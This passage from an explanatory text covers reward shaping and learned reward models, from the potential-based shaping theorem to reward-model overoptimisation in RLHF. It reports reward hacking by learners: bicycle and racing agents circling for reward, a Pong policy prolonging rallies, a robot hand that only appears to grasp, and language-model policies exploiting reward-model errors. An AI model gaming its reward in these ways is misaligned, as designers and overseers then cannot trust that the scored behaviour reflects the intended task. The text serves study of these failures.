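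## Why subgoal rewards go wrong, and the 1999 theorem

A learner can have accurate values and still do the wrong thing if its designer has rewarded the wrong events. Designers often add extra reward to a slow task to speed up learning. Researchers call this a shaping reward, or a subgoal reward if the learner gets it for reaching a point on the way to the goal. But the learner may earn more by collecting the extra reward than by finishing the task.

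### The bicycle and the ball

In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a popular article in Danish, describes how it learned to balance. The program received the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast each was changing. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was seven metres. On average, the program fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

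Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, explain that riding to a particular place was harder because the program had to balance and steer towards the goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's conclusion that the reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

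Circling earns reward because half of every circle leads towards the goal, and the program loses nothing on the other half. If the program earns 1 for each metre it gets closer and the goal is a kilometre away, riding straight there earns 1,000. A lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns about 60, because it brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer before taking it back. After 17 laps the program has earned about 1,020 and the bicycle is back where it started.

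Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a different fault, in which the designer adds a reward for balancing. The program may then circle because turning towards the goal risks a fall, and the total reward for staying upright may exceed the reward for arriving. Either fault could produce circling, but Randløv and Alstrøm blamed the lack of a penalty for driving away from the goal.

A soccer-playing program can fail in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* describes how a program rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it, move away and touch it again instead of trying to win. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports a later case, in which a program playing a racing game went in circles instead of finishing the race. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of feedback on its behaviour might have prevented this.

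### What a checkpoint is worth

Suppose a designer places a checkpoint on the way to a goal. The checkpoint pays 1 on every visit, and the learner can step in and out of it so that it visits on every second step. The goal pays 10, is 20 steps away and ends the run. With γ at 0.99, the two choices are worth

circling: 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50

finishing: 10 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 8

A learner that calculates perfectly will circle forever. The same fault kept the rat stepping in and out of the last corridor, but here the designer chose the reward.

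The designer could raise the reward for the goal, and with these numbers finishing becomes better than circling once that reward exceeds about 61. But if γ is 0.999, circling is worth about 500 and the goal reward must exceed about 510. The loop therefore becomes more valuable as the learner looks further ahead, which it must do to handle a long chain of subproblems. The designer could instead reduce the checkpoint reward to less than about 0.16, but this also weakens the guidance it provides. Either way, the designer has to know roughly how long the task takes and how quickly the learner can repeat the loop.

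Paying for the checkpoint only once prevents circling, provided that the learner can tell whether it has already collected the reward. It may still lead the learner out of its way. If visiting the checkpoint makes the journey ten steps longer, the discounted value of the goal falls by about 0.8. A checkpoint reached on the fifth step is worth about 0.96, so the learner will take the detour even though the original task gives it no reason to. (A language model that earns a reward for each step of a solution can similarly gain by adding steps.)

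Newell's rule of withholding credit until the larger goal is achieved would also stop the circling, but it would remove the early reward that the checkpoint was meant to provide.

### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids these problems. The designer first gives every situation s a score, Φ(s), called its potential. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

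γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. The learner gains by moving to a place with a higher potential and normally loses by moving back. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition does not change which policies are best, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof is short if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Suppose the learner passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its total extra reward, discounted in the usual way, is

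[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the next subtracts it. The second bracket adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After n steps, only two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, the first of these shrinks to zero, so the total extra reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, and their order stays the same. If the environment involves chance, the terms cancel in every possible sequence of events, so they also cancel in the average.

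The designer can turn the checkpoint reward into one of this kind by giving the checkpoint a potential of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and every other place a potential of 0. Entering the checkpoint still gives a reward of 0.99 × (1/0.99) = 1. Leaving it now gives a reward of about −1.01, which is discounted to −1 because it comes one step later, so each round trip adds up to zero. The value of circling falls from about 50 to 0, while finishing is still worth about 8.

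Klassen's slides show the same correction in a simplified version of the bicycle problem. Four places in a row lead to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, every other step gives −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the learner gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row also add 3 for a step forward, but they subtract 3 for a step back. Going forward and back then gives a total of −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

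The formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is also the prediction error of a learner that has values Φ and receives no primary reward. Subtracting the old potential makes the checkpoint loop worthless, just as subtracting the old value stopped the growth in Minsky's loop.

### How a reward that cancels can help

The extra rewards cancel over the whole run, but the learner receives them one at a time and can learn from each. If potential rises towards the goal, the learner can be rewarded for its first correct move even if it has never reached the goal.

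Ng and colleagues tested this on square grids, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and there was no discounting. The learner's chosen move succeeded with probability 0.8, and otherwise the learner moved in a random direction. Since a move towards the goal made about 0.8 steps of progress on average, they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and used this estimate as the potential. The potential is −12.5 at a distance of ten steps and −11.25 at nine, so a step closer brings a shaping reward of 1.25, and a step further away brings −1.25. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) say in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that shaping with a suitable potential made training on such grids much more efficient.

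In another experiment, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The researchers used the potential

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps the learner needs to reach the goal directly. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The learner earns 10 for each of these subgoals but cannot collect the same flag twice, because the description of each situation includes the flags it already has.

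### Why no other form is always safe

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any added reward not based on potentials can make the wrong policy the best one in some environment. If two routes of equal length connect the same two places, potentials give both the same total shaping reward after discounting. Other bonuses might add up to 3 on one route and 2 on the other. If the original task favours the second route by 0.5, these bonuses make the first route better by 0.5.

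According to Brown University's slides, the shaping rewards must add up to zero on every loop when there is no discounting. Height on a hill has the same property, since a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as much as they descended. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) similarly describes the potential function as a landscape laid over the possible situations.

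This result applies to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing how the environment works. In a particular environment, other changes may be harmless. A checkpoint that gives a reward of 0.1 per visit doesn't have the required form, but in the example above the total reward for circling would be only about 5, so finishing is still the best choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in any given task. However, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that when the designer has only certain kinds of partial knowledge about the environment, potential-based rewards are still the only additions guaranteed to be safe.

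### Runs that end

The proof assumed that the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If a run ends after n steps, this term remains, and it depends on where the run ended. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting place with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are

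worthless ending: 0 + 1,000γ

valuable ending: 100 + 10γ

When γ is 0.99, these are 990 and about 110, so the learner chooses the worthless ending. It does so whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1).

The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends. In this example, both shaping rewards become zero and the learner again compares 0 with 100. In a longer run, the final step subtracts the potential the learner has built up. Grześ had earlier suggested making the last shaping reward zero instead, but this doesn't work because a designer can give the places just before the endings unequal potentials, and the learner would then keep the difference.

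The same rule applies if a program stops every run after a fixed number of steps, as many do. The place where a run stops may then need a potential of zero in that run, but it keeps its usual potential in runs that continue past it. A programmer who overlooks this can reward the learner for being in a promising place when time runs out.

### Potentials that change

Designers can also let the learner work out the potential while it learns the task, but this could break the cancellation. Suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 1 when the learner arrives, but the learner lowers it to 0.5 before leaving. If leaving subtracts only 0.5, the learner keeps nearly half of the reward for arriving. It can repeat this gain if the potential is back at 1 when it next arrives.

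Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the program can avoid this by using the potential each place had when the learner arrived there. When the learner leaves, the program subtracts that same potential from the reward, even if the place's potential has changed since. They also showed that the best policy stays the same even with random potentials that never settle. Other researchers had thought that a potential must settle before the learner's policy could.

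Their argument still requires the final term to shrink to zero. If γ is 0.99 and the potentials grow by 2 per cent on every step, this term grows by about 1 per cent per step. A potential learned by a diverging program would therefore not be safe.

The guarantee is weaker when several learners share an environment. Potential-based rewards preserve the set of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no learner can do better by changing only its own policy. But some equilibria may be better than others, and shaping can change which one the learners reach.

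### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora proved that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the learner's starting values. He compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with values higher by Φ(s) for every action in each state s. If both have the same experiences, their values change by the same amount at every step.

For example, suppose one learner's values all start at 0. When it first enters the checkpoint, it receives a shaping reward of 1 and no primary reward, so its prediction error is 1. The other learner gets no reward, but it starts with a value of about 1.01 for the checkpoint and 0 for the place before it. Its prediction error is also 1 (0.99 × 1.01 − 0).

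The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing values, because in each situation the second learner's values are all higher by the same amount, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. Wiewiora concluded that a designer whose program stores a separate value for each situation could use the potential as the starting values instead of shaping the rewards. Setting the starting values is harder in a network, where one weight affects many values, so shaping may still have an advantage there.

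This equivalence explains why even a very bad potential is safe in the long run. It acts like a wrong starting value, whose effect fades if the program stores its values in a table, discounts future rewards and keeps trying every action. The equivalence does not cover potentials that change during learning, because the starting values cannot reflect later changes.

### Safe but useless

Wiewiora warns that if the starting values are too low, the time a learner needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. High starting values can make the search much faster in deterministic environments, because the learner lowers its estimate of each place it tries and moves on to others. A potential that is too low in the wrong places can therefore delay learning for an impractically long time.

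Even an ideal potential may not help if the learner's initial values are poorly chosen. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used a 25-by-25 grid and set each cell's potential to its value under the best policy. The best action in each cell then has a shaped value of exactly 0, and every worse action has a negative one. When all the learner's values started at −1 or 1, the learner did not find a reliable route within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly, though its performance took longer to settle.

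These results depend on how the learner chooses actions. If every estimated value starts at 1, even the best action turns out worse than estimated, so the learner has to try them all, perhaps several times. If every value starts at −1, a poor action worth −0.02 turns out better than estimated, and the learner may keep choosing it without trying a better one. According to Müller and Kudenko, the values should ideally start slightly below 0, so that the learner raises its estimate of the best action and lowers its estimates of the others.

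Adjusting a network's starting values in this way can be hard, so Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential instead. With γ at 0.99, for example, lowering the potential of every non-ending place by 1 adds 0.01 to the reward for each ordinary step. An ending must keep a potential of 0, so entering one, good or bad, adds 1 to the reward. This does not change the best policy, but it may encourage the learner to end its early runs as soon as it can.

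A smooth potential can also penalise small amounts of progress. If the potential rises from 50 to 50.4 and γ is 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. At this level, the potential has to rise by more than about 0.5 for the shaping reward to be positive. The total over the run is still correct, but the early rewards have the wrong sign.

Most successful robotics projects have used ordinary shaping rewards without this guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid learning to run. One reason may be that engineers often want the extra rewards to change the result, for example by making a robot walk more smoothly. Before this study, experiments with potentials had mostly involved grids and other simple systems.

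The theorem does not help if the original reward is faulty. If a chess program is rewarded mainly for taking pieces instead of winning, potential-based shaping preserves that mistake.

### Using the learner's own values

The correct values are a natural choice of potential, but a designer who knew them would not need to train the program. One alternative is to learn approximate values first. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) suggests that this can speed up learning if the program learns the approximate values faster than the main ones.

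Adamczyk and colleagues use the learner's current values themselves. Their potential is

Φ(s) = ηV(s)

where V(s) is the learner's present estimate for its best action in s, and η is a number that the designer chooses. This resembles Minsky's channel Zu, because the learner's own estimates become a source of reward. The difference is that the learner loses the potential of the place it leaves. For a situation with one possible action, a full update is

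new V(s) = r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s′)

To find out when this is stable, Adamczyk and colleagues used a contraction argument like the one for ordinary updates. Each update multiplies the largest gap between two sets of values by at most

|η| + γ|1 + η|

This is below 1 only if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ at 0.9 the upper limit is about 0.053, and with γ at 0.99 it is about 0.005. Within these limits, the values converge to the correct values divided by 1 + η. The best policy stays the same, because every correct value shrinks in the same proportion. The potential converges to η/(1 + η) times the correct values. (The formula in the statement of their theorem omits the η on top, but their derivation includes it.)

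Beyond the limit, the two signals A and B, which lead only to each other, can move further apart. If η is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and there is no outside reward, each full update multiplies the gap between them by −1.09, so the gap changes sign and grows in size by 9 per cent. If A starts at 0.02 and B at 0, then after 50 rounds A is about 0.74 and B about −0.74. Without shaping, both would have shrunk almost to zero.

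A learner that moves only a tenth of the way on each update avoids this problem. In each round, the gap shrinks by about a fifth and the sum of the two values by about 1 per cent. For simple value learning, Adamczyk and colleagues showed that their method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same amount. In the unstable example, the effective learning rate was 1.1, so each correction overshot, but the same η can be harmless with a smaller learning rate.

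This may help to explain why settings far above the limit worked in practice. On a small grid with γ at 0.8, where the limit is about 0.11, learning was fastest at about three times the limit, taking roughly 20 per cent fewer updates than learning without shaping. In Atari games, with γ at 0.99, the best overall setting was about 2, nearly 400 times the limit. But the Atari program used a neural network to learn action values, so neither the proof nor the simple equivalence applies to it directly.

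Adamczyk and colleagues tested the new method on 40 Atari games with six non-zero settings of η. With the best setting for each game, the score improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but fell in six. Choosing the best of six settings after seeing the results favours the new method, especially with only five runs per setting. The median score across all the games, which is a better measure of the overall effect, rose from about 45 to 60 per cent of the human score.

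The program did much better, in both how fast it learned and how well it played, when it took its potential from the current network rather than the target network. Work on divergence would suggest the opposite, since a target network changes more slowly and might be expected to provide a steadier potential. Shaping of this kind adds no outside signal, so it gives the learner no new evidence about whether its values are correct.

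### Subgoals as separate tasks

Designers can also make each subgoal a separate task with its own reward and policy. A robot might learn one skill for leaving a room and another for climbing stairs, and a higher-level policy would decide when to use each. Each subgoal reward then affects only the training of its own skill, and the skill ends when the robot reaches the subgoal. This prevents the robot from circling to collect the same reward repeatedly, but it can learn every skill well and still do the whole task badly.

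Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method divides a task into subtasks, and those into smaller subtasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* explains that when the programmer defines subgoals, the learner has fewer policies to consider. The learner aims for recursive optimality, which *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) defines as each subtask having the best policy for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

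A robot is in a room with two exits. The left exit is three steps away and the right exit is four. The robot's destination is another 12 steps from the left exit, but only four from the right. If the robot has been trained to leave the room as quickly as possible, it will go left and take 15 steps to reach its destination, even though going right would take only eight.

The tutorial contrasts this with hierarchical optimality, in which the robot would choose the exit that gives the shortest total journey. A programmer can achieve this in MAXQ by giving the room-leaving skill the destination as an input. The robot then has more to learn, because the best exit may differ for each destination. Even then, it finds only the best policy that the division into subtasks allows.

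Dietterich also used the values that MAXQ learns for the whole task to improve the policy after training. The robot reconsiders its choice at every step instead of following each skill to its end. In the example, after one step to the right, the robot is closer to the right exit than the left, so the existing skill would continue right and the whole journey would take eight steps. A robot that compares its next moves will therefore go right. However, if it starts one step further to the left, moving right would not yet change which exit the skill chooses, so a single round of improvement would still send it left. Dietterich's experiments showed that the approach can be effective.

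### Skills that do not connect

A different failure occurs when one skill ends somewhere the next cannot start. Suppose a robot has one skill for reaching a door handle and another for turning it. The robot gets the full reward for reaching wherever its hand touches the handle, but the turning skill works only if the hand has a firm grip, so both skills may pass their own tests and still fail to open the door when used in sequence.

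Small mismatches add up over a long chain. If a task needs five skills and each succeeds nine times in ten from a suitable starting position, the chain should succeed about 59 per cent of the time. If each skill leaves the robot in a suitable position for the next skill only eight times in ten, the success rate falls to about 24 per cent.

George Konidaris and Andrew Barto proposed skill chaining, a method for making skills connect, in 2009. The program first learns a skill that reaches the final goal, and also learns where that skill can start and still succeed. These starting places become the target for the next skill it learns, which comes immediately before the first one in the task. The program continues backwards until the chain reaches the place where the program usually starts. Akhil Bagaria and Konidaris later extended the method to problems with many more variables.

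The subgoals in this method spread backwards from the goal, as Hull's learned reward does. A place becomes a subgoal because the next skill has succeeded from there, which ties each subgoal to the primary reward. But the program has to estimate where each skill works, and the estimate may be wrong. If a later skill changes after the earlier ones have been trained, the earlier skills' targets may be out of date, just as stored values in a maze are when the food has moved.

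### Subgoals that ignore costs

Skills can connect perfectly and still lose too much reward along the way. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two rooms joined by a hallway. The learner starts in one room and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Each step in an area between its starting place and the hallway gives a reward of −1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best route goes around this area and has a discounted return of about 0.84.

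The hallway is an obvious subgoal, since the learner has to pass through it. If the designer rewards a skill only for reaching the hallway quickly, the skill will learn to go straight through the penalty area, where a single step loses more reward than the final goal gives. The skill does what its own reward requires, but that reward leaves out the main task's penalty for crossing the area.

Sutton and colleagues avoid this by including all the ordinary rewards in the subtask. The learner tries to maximise

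R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹z(s_K)

where K is the step on which the skill stops, s_K is the place where it stops, and z is the value of stopping there. This stopping value is the learner's estimate of the rewards still to come in the main task, plus a bonus if the place has a particular feature, such as being the hallway. Without the bonus, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and the learner would probably gain nothing by solving it separately.

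The size of the bonus comes from the learner's own value estimates, which are weighted sums of features. A feature's weight may change with the learner's circumstances, so the bonus replaces the current weight with one of the highest the feature has had. The learner can then prepare a skill for times when reaching that feature is especially valuable.

They compared the two hallway skills by giving a planning program accurate information about what each skill and each ordinary move would do. The program found the best route much faster with the skill that accounted for penalties than with ordinary moves alone. With the shortest-path skill, it was slower than with ordinary moves alone. The researchers suggest that considering an extra option may have taken time, or that the skill may rarely have been part of a good route. The program still always found the best route because it could use ordinary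 moves. If it had been forced to use the shortest-path skill, it would have gone through the high-penalty area every time.

Counting the penalties does not help if the stopping value is too large. Suppose the route around the penalized area takes ten steps and the direct route takes five, three of them in the area, for a total penalty of about 3. If stopping in the hallway is worth 1, arriving five steps sooner gains only about 0.05, so the learner avoids the area. If stopping is worth 100, arriving sooner gains about 4.7, which exceeds the penalty, so the learner goes straight through.

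## Learned judges in place of the trainer, 2017 to 2026

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful answer, nobody can write down the right reward, but people can usually tell which of two attempts is better. Since 2017, researchers have used these judgments to train reward models, which predict how a judge would score an output, and then trained policies on the predicted scores. Like Minsky's unit U, a reward model extends the trainer's judgments to cases the trainer never saw.

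### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method on simulated robots and Atari games. Their program ran three processes at once:

1. The policy acted, and a standard learning method adjusted it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. The program took pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour, and a person chose the better clip in each pair.
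3. The reward model adjusted its parameters to fit all the choices so far, and the policy then learned from the new predictions.

A formula connects choices with scores. If r(A) is the total reward that the model predicts for clip A, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A 73 per cent, this loss is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when the person chooses B. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same formula as a standard choice for language models, with whole answers in place of clips.

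Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to have an average of 0 and a constant spread. Rescaling stops the rewards from growing without limit, but they may still favour the wrong behaviour.

On eight simulated robot tasks, a policy trained with a reward model fitted to 700 human comparisons did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons computed from the true reward, the policy did slightly better than one trained on the true reward directly. The researchers suggest that the reward model gave positive rewards to any behaviour usually followed by high reward. If so, it had learned to reward early signs of success, as Minsky hoped unit U would.

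### When the comparisons stopped

Christiano and colleagues also tested giving the reward model comparisons only at the beginning of training. They computed the labels from the game's real score instead of asking people. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

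The researchers' explanation is that the policy's behaviour changed during training, so the early comparisons captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at *Pong* loses many points and wins few. Clips of its play give a reward model plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad, but little about how to beat the opponent. Once the policy stopped missing, it faced situations that the labels didn't cover. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

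### The learned score rises and the true score falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of failure in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy on a smaller model's scores and checked the policy's answers with the gold model.

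They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. If every answer the new policy gives is 7.4 times likelier than before, the KL is 2. With d as the square root of the KL, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

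where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The first term describes the gain from following the learned score, and the second describes a loss that grows faster than the gain.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7, returns to its starting level of 0 when d is 7.4, and is negative after that. In this formula, the gain always disappears at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak. The learned score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a researcher who watched only that score would see steady progress.

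The researchers found a similar curve for best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Its formula is R(d) = d(α − βd), with different constants. They chose it from data with n up to 1,000 and successfully predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues mainly blame the downturn on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models still perform poorly on unfamiliar material. Random errors in the learned scores cannot fully explain the downturn. If each learned score were the gold score plus ordinary noise, selecting high scores would raise the gold score less than expected, but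 it would still rise.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that train the policy directly on preferences, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the downturn and may have made it worse.

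Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move with a given number of comparisons, M. They argued that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of the answers compared. If quality follows a bell curve with spread σ, the best of N answers beats the average by at most about σ√(2 log N). A policy that moves a distance K, measured as KL, can gain at most σ√(2K). Moving much further than log M therefore brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful distance by only 2.3.

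Experiments tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels were free of errors, the highest gold score grew in line with √(log M), which accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. For the smallest reward model, though, log M fitted almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they do not show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning would follow the same curve.

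### When the loop closes

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the downturn came from the policy exploiting errors in a fixed reward model, not from a feedback loop. A loop begins to form when the next reward model is trained on the policy's own outputs, because the policy then influences which errors are found. If it never writes a certain kind of answer, nobody judges that kind, and a false score for it can remain uncorrected, like the rat's false values for side passages it never revisits.

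This connection can still be useful, because a policy that exploits a reward model's error produces many examples of it. If people judge those examples, the next reward model gets information from outside the loop and learns to score them lower.

The loop closes completely when the policy also supplies the verdicts. In self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues described in 2024, one model writes answers and judges them, and the verdicts train its next version. This is close to Minsky's channel Zu, through which unit U's own signals return to it as if they were the Trainer's. (A related method rewards the answer that a model gives most often.)

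Liu and colleagues find that models that reason better also tend to judge better, especially in mathematics and programming, so a model that judges its own answers might improve its verdicts as its answers improve. But the same weakness can affect both, as when a model that does not know a fact writes a false answer and then approves it.

Suppose a judge in such a loop scores a confident answer 0.5 higher than an equally good plain one. By the comparison formula, it picks the confident answer 62 per cent of the time. If it labels many such pairs at that rate, a new judge trained on the labels ends up with the same gap of 0.5, so the error persists, as in an undiscounted loop of two values. If each label instead records whichever answer has the higher score, the confident answer wins every comparison. No finite gap fits that result perfectly, so the gap widens for as long as training continues.

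Now suppose that people with no preference for confidence supply a tenth of the labels. In the version where the error persisted, the judge's excess preference shrinks by a tenth each round, as it would with a discount factor of 0.9, and falls from 12 percentage points to about 4 after ten rounds. In the version where the gap widened, the human labels stop it from growing beyond 2.9, where the confident answer wins 95 per cent of comparisons. A small share of outside verdicts can therefore stop the gap from growing without limit and still leave the target more distorted than it was at the start.

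In a self-rewarding model the effect is less direct. The verdicts change how the model writes, which also changes how it judges because it uses the same weights for both. The example therefore shows how errors can persist or grow, but not how quickly they would in practice.

### What human labels cost

Fresh human labels are the most direct remedy, since the policy cannot change them. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. That is cheap for short video game clips, but a long answer or a computer program takes far longer to check.

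Human verdicts can also reward the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced this behavior. Gao and colleagues' experiments exclude this problem because they treat the gold model's verdict as correct by definition.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

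A cheaper stabiliser subtracts a penalty from the learned score as the policy moves away from the model it started as. For an answer y to a prompt x, the reward becomes

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π and π₀ are the probabilities of the answer under the current policy and the starting model, and β here sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL.

The best policy under this reward multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a flaw in the reward model adds 1 to an answer's score, that answer's probability relative to others grows by a factor of 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit an error but doesn't correct the error, and it limits genuine improvements in the same way.

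Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Repeated training can also weaken the limit. If each round starts from the previous round's policy and measures the penalty against it, the 7.4-fold increase can recur every round. After four rounds with the same flaw, the answer would be nearly 3,000 times more likely than at the start.

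### Several judges

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores. They also asked people to judge the pairs on which the three models disagreed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Using the lowest score instead of the average is more cautious, because an answer then has to satisfy every judge. If each of three judges independently overrated one bad answer in ten, all three would overrate the same bad answer only once in a thousand. But judges that learn from the same comparisons are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues which found, in the words of its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Each extra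 judge also adds to the computation needed for training, because it has to score every answer.

### Four rounds of retraining

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what would happen if researchers collected fresh labels and trained a new reward model at regular intervals. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the gold score becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak then moves k times further out and becomes k times higher. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise it from 1.36 to about 5.4. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds.

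Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, directly tested repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters again took the place of people. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, a new reward model learned from the labels, and the policy trained for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

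They varied three parts of the procedure. The new reward model could learn from the latest labels, from all labels so far, or from a sample of fixed size drawn from every round. The policy could train on the newest reward model or on a combination of old and new ones. Each round could start from the original model, the last policy, or a blend of earlier policies.

Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, as the reward models came closer to the gold model. But for most versions the gains diminished after three rounds, and every version still had some over-optimisation after four. The results did not show the steady growth in Gao and colleagues' formula.

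Keeping all the labels worked much better than the alternatives, but it requires more training. Over four rounds, with one pass through the data in each, the reward model trains on 10,000 labelled pairs, compared with 4,000 if it sees only the latest labels. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since one round's 1,000 comparisons are fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed before they began to improve.

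Restarting from the original model in each round was reliable but discarded what the policy had learned. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The worst version combined fixed-size samples of the labels with a policy that continued from the last round. Correcting a reward model therefore does not necessarily repair a policy trained on the faulty one, just as correcting one link in Minsky's chain does not change the values the machine has already derived from it.

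### EvoRS: revising the reward during training

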